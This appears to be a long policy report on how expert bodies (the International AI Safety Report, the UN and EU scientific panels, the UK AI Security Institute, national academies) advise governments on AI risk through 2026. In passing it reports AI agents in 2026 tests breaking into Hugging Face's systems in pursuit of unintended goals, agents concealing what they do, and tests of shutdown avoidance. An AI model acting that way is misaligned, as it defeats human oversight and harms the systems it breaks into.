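Hinton, Bengio and LeCun nearly agree on the first two questions. The next two concern systems that nobody has built, and Bengio admits there are no statistics on machines more capable than people, so researchers have to reason more like social scientists. Tests can narrow these questions over time, for example by measuring whether current models try to avoid being shut down. But researchers may interpret the same result differently. The incidents of 2026 strengthened Hinton and Bengio's case for oversight, while LeCun saw them only as bad engineering.

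Evidence can inform the decision about what to do under uncertainty, but it cannot settle it. Bengio illustrates this with two physicists who considered in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi put the chance at about 10 per cent and thought the cautious course was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. They could agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. Bengio thinks scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but decision-makers should take precautions under uncertainty. LeCun gives more weight to the benefits that would be lost through delay.

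Sutton and Hinton make similar forecasts and disagree almost entirely about values. The Turing Award is not given for judgment about whether humanity should hand over to machines, and a scientific body has no special standing to decide that question. The molecular biologists of 1975 mostly kept to the hazards of their experiments and avoided the wider ethical questions of genetic engineering. Outsiders criticised this narrow focus, but it made agreement easier.

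### Choosing a laureate

Critics of AI's scientific leaders complain that a politician can always find a laureate to support a decision already made. In 2023 the US Senate heard from Turing Award winners on both sides within two months, so senators could cite one in support of either position. In July Bengio told a judiciary subcommittee that AI could become dangerous within years and needed urgent regulation. In September LeCun urged the intelligence committee to protect open models.

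California's Senate Bill 1047 is a better test of the split's effect because it required a decision. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. In 2024, Hinton and Bengio backed it, while LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist at Stanford, campaigned against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Technology companies and senior Democrats had also lobbied him, so he might well have vetoed it without any scientists' support, but the split allowed him to do so without defying the field. He then asked Li and two other academics to lead a report on what the state should do instead, and it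 helped shape a narrower law he signed a year after the veto.

Biology's leaders were divided too, but the Asilomar organisers put a single text to an open vote, and the dissenters, including Watson and Lederberg, lost. The NIH could therefore adopt the statement at once, and an official who preferred Watson's opinion would have had to overrule a large majority on the record. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have never had to vote on the same draft. Each signs the letters he agrees with, and nobody counts the researchers who read a letter and declined to sign, so a reader cannot tell whether 400 signatures represent most of the field or a small part of it.

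A vote would not be enough by itself. The biologists were deciding about experiments that people in the room were doing, but almost nobody who signs these letters controls a frontier training run. The Forecasting Research Institute's result also suggests that trying to agree on a probability of extinction would fail. Narrower questions might work better. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun might largely agree on whether companies should test models with hacking abilities on internet-connected computers, and on what an incident report should contain. A convener could record their dissent on the rest.

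## Expert panels created by governments and the UN, 2023–2026

In November 2023, governments began paying for a written record of what AI experts agree and disagree about. That month, the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. They also supported a regular scientific assessment of those risks. The UK commissioned it and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's notice on how the work is organised, *International AI Safety Report*.

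### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bommasani counts 96 experts who contributed to the 2025 edition, including an advisory panel. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated the panel's members.

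The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. A government therefore cannot delete a finding it dislikes. However, no government has committed itself to any particular sentence, so a minister can welcome the report and then ignore it.

The writers use both peer-reviewed and other work, choosing sources for their originality, their impact and how openly the authors describe their methods, limitations and opposing views. This keeps the report fairly current but leaves much to the writers' judgment. The writers finished the 2025 edition in early December 2024, but before it was published OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model, o3. Bengio had to add a note about them.

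Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the range of views without trying to negotiate a common one. The UK government said the interim version highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The 2025 edition reported agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Experts also disagreed over whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

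The 2026 edition has a narrower subject, the emerging risks of the most capable systems, but the range of opinion in it is nearly as wide. It describes progress up to 2030 as something that might level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research. It reports early signs of behaviour that could contribute to a loss of control, though not at a level that would allow one, and experts still disagreed greatly about how likely such a loss was. Economists were similarly divided over AI's effect on jobs. The report predates the containment failures of summer 2026.

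Reporting that "some experts" hold a view is an honest way to treat disagreement, but it gives officials little help in weighing the views, because a reader cannot tell whether "some" means one in twenty or half. The surveys of AI researchers are flawed, but they at least attach numbers to opinions.

Bommasani considers the report the best evidence synthesis available for AI policy and thinks it should remain one. More than a hundred people already spend many months on it, and he does not think they could also work on forming a consensus. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the team with doing a lot in a short time, and suggested that a shared, science-based picture is an important first step towards countries acting together.

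The picture is less widely shared than it was. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one.

The summits that launched the report have also moved away from its subject, AI safety. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and the UK refused to sign the closing declaration. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. Bommasani wants the summits to continue but does not think scientists can reach a consensus there, because the discussions are too general and too close to international politics.

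### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The UN drew partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) when it set up its panel on AI, according to TRT World's *UN steps in to help governments regulate AI*. The UN created the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change, and the IPCC has the best-known procedure for getting scientists and governments to accept the same text.

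Governments first agree on a report's outline. They and other organisations then nominate experts, submitting each person's CV, publications and field. The Bureau, a committee of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses authors for their expertise and to balance regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines.

Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and adaptation to them, and ways to limit it. Instead of voting, they meet repeatedly and argue until they have an assessment they can defend, which Bommasani calls reasoned agreement. If they can't agree, they can set out the competing interpretations in the text. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments join them in reviewing the second. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications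 and addressed about 78,000 comments.

Authors describe what remains uncertain using calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probability. Without it, one reader might take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 90 per cent.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
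| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Strictly, this vocabulary expresses how probable authors think something is, though Bommasani treats it as a way to express disagreement among them. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, covers how much evidence they have and how much the studies agree.

In the last, political stage, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room, and approve it only when nobody objects to any sentence. Delegates cannot rewrite the underlying chapters, and authors can reject wording that contradicts them. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts from the summary on limiting climate change because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

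A government finds it hard to dispute a sentence it has approved. In 2021 every IPCC member government, including several that depend on oil revenue, accepted that human influence had unequivocally warmed the climate. Bommasani credits the IPCC with broad changes in international practice and links its reports to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. This seems generous, since global emissions are far higher than in 1988, when the IPCC was founded, but the treaties would have been harder to negotiate without an agreed account of the science.

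The IPCC also had to change its procedures after its 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national academies, to review the whole process, and the IPCC then adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

### How the UN panel on AI came about

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in September 2024. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who write a yearly report and shorter briefs when they see a need. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

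The reports cover only non-military uses of AI and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore tell governments that companies' safeguards are failing, but not what rules to set. By contrast, the Asilomar organisers recommended specific levels of containment for different kinds of experiment in 1975.

Independence was the most difficult issue in the negotiations. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that his bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any means of influence. Most countries agreed to keep large technology companies at a distance. They also distrusted the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money, and did not want the UN's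 digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The panel's findings do not need UN approval.

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the UN's panel on artificial intelligence. Three UN bodies, including the digital office, reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The experts come from 37 countries, with two from the United States, and serve for three years in a personal capacity.

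### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly would probably have approved the list without a vote if the United States had not demanded one. The list passed 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Inquirer, she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

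Her complaint about transparency has some basis, because the Assembly voted on a single list of names that UN staff had drawn up. The argument about authority is weaker, since the panel can only write reports. But the government with the most power over frontier AI companies rejected the panel before it had met.

Some supporters had reservations too. The UK's delegate urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee, whom the Ukrainian delegate linked to the management of a state-owned bank.

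### The preliminary report and the first brief

The panel first met online on 3 March 2026. Guterres asked its members to settle their working methods, form working groups and produce an assessment within a few months, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They met in person in Madrid in April and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Governments discussed it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A fuller report is due before the next dialogue, in May 2027.

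An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, so one that AI scientists started in 2020, the year of GPT-3, would be finishing about now. A yearly report avoids that delay, but Oweke points out that IPCC authors use the time for extensive review. He adds that the AI panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns mainly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel also says that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The report covers seven subjects, from the state of the science to human rights and children's safety. Ressa told reporters that "no expert today can promise you" the most advanced systems will do as instructed, according to The National.

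The UN's preliminary report reflects "a broad consensus", and none of the 40 members has to endorse every point. The US academies and the Asilomar organisers both asked for more than that. Readers of the report cannot tell which points any member rejected.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI started without rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. At the IPCC, an assembly of all the member governments decides these rules. Governments could not agree on similar rules for the AI panel, so, Oweke writes, they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency" that did not specify who would write them. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found that the panel had still not explained how it decides on content when members disagree. The paper argues that the panel "smoothed" over differences it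 was supposed to document. It also criticizes the panel for relying heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do, while warning about companies testing their own systems.

Another weakness is the panel's limited financial disclosure. It names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions, and it does not publish members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. A financial tie does not show that anyone changed a finding, but a full register of interests would have made the story easier to judge. Oweke doubts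 that the panel can keep its distance from the industry with four company employees on it, and notes that some of their employers have been accused of suppressing staff research.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its quickest piece of work, its first thematic brief, on 21 September. It concerned tests that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system. The agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods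 can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

Some governments responded the same day. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* also reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call. Macron's condition would put real pressure on companies if the EU adopted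 it, whereas Guterres could only ask for talks, and his term ends in December.

### Does consensus play down extreme outcomes?

Climate scientists have long argued about whether seeking consensus hides the worst possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because the authors did not think the research supported a number. Michael Oppenheimer, an IPCC author, and three colleagues objected in *Science* that year that governments needed to know about outcomes on which experts had not agreed. In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate for the ice, and the top of the range rose to 82 centimetres.

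Ressa said the panel had deliberately been cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. If a third of the members thought an AI catastrophe likely within ten years and another third thought it absurd, any finding they all accepted would be mild, and an official reading it would not learn about the split. Yet the split may be the most useful thing the experts can tell planners, because governments prepare for pandemics and reactor accidents without a consensus that one is coming.

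One good reply is that experts who exaggerate also do damage. When AFP asked UN panel members in September about former AI company staff who had predicted human extinction, Joelle Barral, a member who works at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, who worries about extinction himself, distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, on which they still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

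The other reply is that a panel can agree on how to describe a danger without agreeing on its probability. In its September brief, the panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. The criticism therefore applies more to the panel's rule for the July report than to the brief. The International AI Safety Report avoids most of the problem by describing the extremes, though it does not weight them.

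### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has an expert panel that works with a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reported that in June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts for two years to advise the office and national authorities. By law, they must be independent of AI developers.

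The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model, order the company to reduce the risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, much as the FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees.

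On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about that year's incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The Commission did not report any answers or formal alert when the panel next met, on 23 November.

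This is still a considerable step, because the October letter could only ask for incidents to be reported, whereas a company that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. But the panel can get evidence only through the AI Office, and outsiders may never see the companies' answers, since companies can claim trade secrecy.

Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Bengio among the members, along with several people who have first-hand knowledge of frontier models. Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn and Hjalmar Wijk come from Apollo Research and METR, non-governmental groups that test frontier models. The panel therefore loses less knowledge than it might from the ban on current company staff, although groups like these often need the companies' cooperation to run their tests.

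### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff produce their own evidence by testing frontier models, often before release, and provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. They have no legal right to access the models, so they rely on agreements with AI companies.

Those agreements proved fragile in September 2026, when the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Other accounts, including The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), describe the instruction as a request. Anthropic did not give the institute its new Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's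 *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who announced on the 12th that the institute would again be able to test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

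No American official seems to have objected to the institute's methods or findings, and its scientific reputation did not protect it. A British law requiring access would be a firmer basis, but it would bind only companies that wanted to sell in Britain, and they could release a model there late or not at all.

### The four bodies and the six sources of authority

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel | UK AI Security Institute |
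|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Evidence synthesis | Evidence synthesis, with some consensus formation | Advice to a regulator, outside the three tasks | Evidence generation |
| Recognised membership | Good: about 100 specialists | Fair: wide range of countries and disciplines | Good: many specialists in frontier AI | Partial: expert staff, but nobody's representatives |
| Agreed procedure | Good: published principles | Weak: unclear rules on disagreement | Good: set out in law | Partial: its own test methods |
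| Independence | Good on content, though the UK provides staff | Fair: free of UN approval, unclear on donors | Good from companies, but the Commission appoints members | Weak: part of a government department |
| Access to evidence | Published research | Published research | Through the AI Office's legal powers | Unreleased models, if companies and Washington allow it |
| Lever | None | None | Strong, if the Commission acts | None in law |
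| A government that listens | The UK and others, but no longer the US | Many, but not the US | The European Commission | The UK |

These ratings are rough, and the one for the EU panel depends on powers that the Commission has only just begun to use. The IPCC would rate higher than any of the four panels on agreed procedure and on whether governments listen. It has no power of its own to compel action either, but the governments that approve its summaries also negotiate the climate treaties.

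Building consensus is the task these bodies do least. The UN panel comes closest, but its 40 members agree among themselves and have no procedure for finding out whether the thousands of researchers outside the panel would accept their conclusions. The IPCC partly addresses this through open review, but a yearly report does not leave enough time for that.

Bengio also has a role in all three bodies. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, while neither Hinton nor LeCun is on either panel. Dozens of other experts share the work, and Bengio has been careful to report views he rejects. But he is a leading figure on one side of the dispute over catastrophic risk, and a government that shares LeCun's view could cite that as a reason to discount all three bodies.

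## What the national academies have done about AI, 2024–2026

Most governments that backed new expert panels on AI already had a national academy they could have asked instead. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes four pieces of work by the US academies: a 2024 meeting on the use of AI in research, 2025 reports on jobs and on biology, and a short 2026 consultation on cybersecurity. None of them is a study of how companies build and test frontier models.

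### The Sunnylands meeting, 2024

The National Academy of Sciences organised the 2024 meeting on its own initiative, with a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania and the trust that runs Sunnylands, an estate in the Californian desert. Participants met online in November 2023 and at Sunnylands on 8–10 February 2024. *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (Korsen, 2024) reports that an endowment for the Academy's own missions supported the retreat. The group therefore had no outside sponsor to answer to, but no government had asked it a question or promised to consider its answer.

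The organisers wanted lessons from biology. They brought to Sunnylands David Baltimore, who had helped to run the 1975 Asilomar conference, Robin Lovell-Badge of the genome-editing summits, and Harold Varmus, a former NIH director. The computer scientists included Eric Horvitz and Barbara Grosz, who had both served on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, and Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon. *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* lists 28 participants, among them Vint Cerf of Google, Mary Gray of Microsoft Research and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

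Twenty-four of the participants published their conclusions that May in the Academy's journal, *PNAS*. Blau, Cerf and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI*, asked scientists to follow five principles:

- Transparent disclosure and attribution: say which AI tools you used, with what settings, and which ideas came from them.
- Verification: answer for the accuracy of anything you infer with a model's help.
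- Documentation: label synthetic data, so that nobody mistakes it for observations of the real world.
- Ethics and equity: reduce the risk of harm, share access to the tools fairly, and keep careful human oversight of AI in peer review, promotions and funding.
- Continuous monitoring, oversight and public engagement: keep checking what AI does to science, and involve the public.

Most of this is advice on good research practice, but Blau and colleagues also wanted developers to publish details of their models, including the training data, and to keep old versions for the long term so that other scientists could repeat a study. They wanted systems to give an accurate measure of confidence when nobody could verify the output. These measures would also have helped outsiders judge whether a model was safe. The group had no way to make developers adopt them, however, and the leading companies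 have since disclosed less about their largest models.

The principles were not binding, though journals and funders could enforce the ones addressed to scientists by rejecting papers or grant applications. Many journals had already adopted disclosure rules in 2023. The editorial committed only its authors, six of whom declared commercial ties to AI, such as a job at Google or Microsoft, a seat on Alphabet's board or shares in AI companies. It did not go through the conflict-of-interest and balance checks that the Academies apply to consensus study committees.

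Blau and colleagues also proposed a more permanent body, a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science. The National Academies would run it on the model of their existing council for research integrity. Its members, including developers and users of AI, would watch for new threats to scientific norms and keep their guidance up to date. The council would deal with AI in science, so it would not judge whether a frontier model was safe to release.

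Marcia McNutt, then the Academy's president, co-wrote the proposal for a council. Kearney's September 2026 article covers the 2024 meeting but does not mention a council. The Academies probably either never set it up or gave it little to do, though the article is short and may leave out other work as well.

In June 2024 the National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society held a two-day forum in London on the same subject. This time DeepMind sent people, including John Jumper, who talked about AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. The organisers did not design the meeting to produce conclusions or recommendations, according to the Academy's official summary, *An inflection point for scientific research*. The summary took more than a year to appear, since one of its footnotes dates from August 2025.

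### Jobs, biology and cybersecurity

The two reports of 2025 were full consensus studies, both requested by someone in government. Congress ordered the one on jobs in a law that took effect on 1 January 2021. The law required the National Science Foundation to pay the Academies for the study but did not require anyone to follow it. The committee, led by Mitchell and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, released its text in November 2024, ChatGPT having come out while the project was under way. The committee thought AI could raise productivity a good deal, but that its effect on jobs and wages would depend on choices by employers and governments that nobody could predict. It wanted much better data on how firms were using AI.

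President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Defense Department to commission the report on biology, a study of how AI might make biological weapons easier to produce and how it might help defend against them. It appeared in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order. The committee judged that existing tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules, but could not design a new virus able to copy itself, partly because the data for training such a tool did not exist. It advised the government to watch for new datasets that would change this.

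That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The result did not refute the committee's judgment, because the researchers had started from a well-known virus that is harmless to people, but the judgment already needed qualifying after six months.

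The Academies have a quicker format, the rapid expert consultation, which they used widely during the Covid-19 pandemic. A few specialists write a short paper on a narrow question, and the Academies review it before release. In 2026, experts using this format concluded that AI would raise cybersecurity risks in the near term but could strengthen cybersecurity in the long run, given investment and coordination. Rapid consultations do not contain policy recommendations, so they give companies and agencies even less to comply with than consensus studies do.

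Another report, from 2025, covers machine learning in safety-critical uses such as vehicles and medical devices, and comes closer to addressing how engineers build and test a system. It sets out a research agenda for showing that such systems are safe. It deals mainly with AI as a component of a particular product whose intended function is already known. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose model.

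This pattern probably arises because agencies sponsor most of the Academies' studies and tend to ask about their own work, such as jobs, weapons or facial recognition. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, for example, commissioned a study of facial recognition, and the committee's January 2024 report recommended federal rules. For most of this period, no American agency was responsible for deciding whether a company could train or release a frontier model, so none needed advice on that decision.

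### AI researchers in the academies

The academies have not shunned AI's leading researchers either. The Royal Society elected Geoffrey Hinton in 1998, long before deep learning succeeded.

| Researcher or executive | Known for | Some of the academies that elected them |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning | Royal Society (1998), US National Academy of Engineering (2016) |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Royal Society (2020) |
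| Yann LeCun | Deep learning | US National Academy of Engineering (2017), US National Academy of Sciences (2021) |
| Andrew Yao | Theory of computation | US National Academy of Sciences (1998), Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017) |
| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | Royal Society (2021) |
| Fei-Fei Li | Computer vision | US National Academies of Engineering and of Medicine (both 2020) |
| Jeff Dean | Google's computing systems and AI research | US National Academy of Engineering (2009) |
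| Demis Hassabis | Co-founding DeepMind | Royal Society (2018) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founding OpenAI | Royal Society (2022) |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla and xAI | Royal Society (2018), US National Academy of Engineering (2022) |

The table is incomplete, but it shows that members with first-hand knowledge of frontier models are not hard to find. They are scattered, however. The American academies of science and of engineering each have a computing section, so an AI researcher might reasonably write to either, whereas a molecular biologist in 1973 knew which one to write to. The split matters less for studies, because committees can draw on both academies, but studies are also divided among boards. The Academies' computing board ran the study on jobs, and their life-sciences board ran the one on AI in biology.

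Britain has four national academies, for science, engineering, medicine, and the humanities and social sciences. After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the Royal Academy of Engineering published a joint statement in which the four called for systems to deal with both AI's immediate effects and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". The British Academy's version, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, ends with a promise that the four will supply experts for horizon scanning, the search for emerging risks, but names no committee, question or deadline. Adrian Smith, who was the Royal Society's president and attended the summit, was less concerned. Smith (2023) wrote that much of the press coverage had emphasised risks that "may, or may not, emerge".

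International statements have the same weakness. In 2019, the science academies of the G7 countries published one on AI and society, addressed to that year's summit. A government can learn from such a statement what the academies' leaders can all accept, but not how many AI researchers agree, because the members do not vote on it. The G7 leaders do not have to reply. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies, also issues statements that its member academies endorse. It could do more, since in 2016 it absorbed the InterAcademy Council, which had reviewed the climate panel's procedures in 2010.

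The academies also meet in pairs. *AI, science and the UK–EU relationship at the Royal Society*, a participant's account of a meeting with the European Commission, mentions earlier ones with the United States, China, France and India. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may reveal who said what. This helps people talk frankly but does not produce a position that anyone could cite.

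### Contracts and staff

In 2025 sponsors of the US academies cancelled contracts on a scale that Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of the National Academy of Sciences, calls "unprecedented". *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, lost more than 50 federal contracts. The council cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and merged five programme divisions into two centres with fewer boards and committees.

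The Academy published its 2025 accounts on 31 July 2026. They show how spending by the Research Council changed in a year.

| Research Council spending | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Total | Down 8%, from $205 million to $189 million |
| Its own work, such as committee meetings and staff pay | Down 14% |
| Grants and fellowships that it passes on to others | Up 12% |
| Money from the National Science Foundation | Down 27% |
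| Money from NASA | Down 20% |
| Money from the Department of Energy | Up 10% |

For AI, the drop in funding from the NSF matters most, because the NSF funds academic computer science and had commissioned the study of jobs. A spokesperson for the Academies told Zhang that the figures do not measure cancelled awards, since an award often pays for several years of work. For the same reason, the 2026 accounts could look worse.

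The Academy itself finished 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million. It had frozen hiring, collected almost four times as much in members' dues as the year before and received more in donations. The financial trouble began before Trump returned to office. According to *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025), the organisation ran deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023. In June 2025 its staff expected up to 250 lay-offs.

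In 2026 Trump and other Republicans proposed ending all federal funding for the Academies, alleging conflicts of interest on some of their climate panels. In August the Academies hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of their current studies, told Zhang that the leadership had tried to keep a low profile to avoid provoking the administration and had done "nothing to limit the attacks on science". He also said that the staff shortages were delaying work paid for by private donors. Nobody has shown that any of this stopped a study of frontier AI. But the administration had objected to the UN panel as a threat to American technology, so it was unlikely to welcome such a study, and offending it would have been risky for the Academies.

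### The mathematicians' letter to the Royal Society

On 16 September 2026, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, all mathematicians, wrote to its president, the geneticist Paul Nurse, expressing "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". OpenAI had recently announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that people had worked on for about 90 years. Times Higher Education quotes the signatories as saying that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now matched the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, and that there was a significant chance of superhuman ability soon.

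The letter was unusual because it did not rely on what companies said about their products. Green (2026) explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often dismissed warnings about AI as company hype, but mathematicians could see for themselves that the progress was real. The signatories of the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* told him that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. This rule excluded Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, because he had worked with the AI industry on several projects. Tao supported the letter and published Green's post on his blog. The rule made the letter more independent but excluded a signatory who knew the systems unusually well.

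Their claim about mathematics was well supported, since an expert can check whether a proof is right. They then argued that the systems were "highly likely" to be comparably strong in cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation. This was an inference about areas outside their field. The break-ins that AI agents had carried out that summer supported it for cybersecurity. It is weaker for biology, where a researcher may need laboratory results that reasoning cannot replace.

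The mathematicians told the Royal Society that they believed there was an emergency, and asked it "to use its influence to convey this view to government and the media". They did not ask it to declare an emergency, as some press reports said, nor did they ask for a study, a meeting of AI researchers or a vote among the Fellows. The biologists who wrote to the American academy in 1973 had asked for a committee to examine the problem, and the Academy could set one up without first agreeing with them. The Royal Society could not do what the mathematicians asked without endorsing their conclusion, or at least appearing to.

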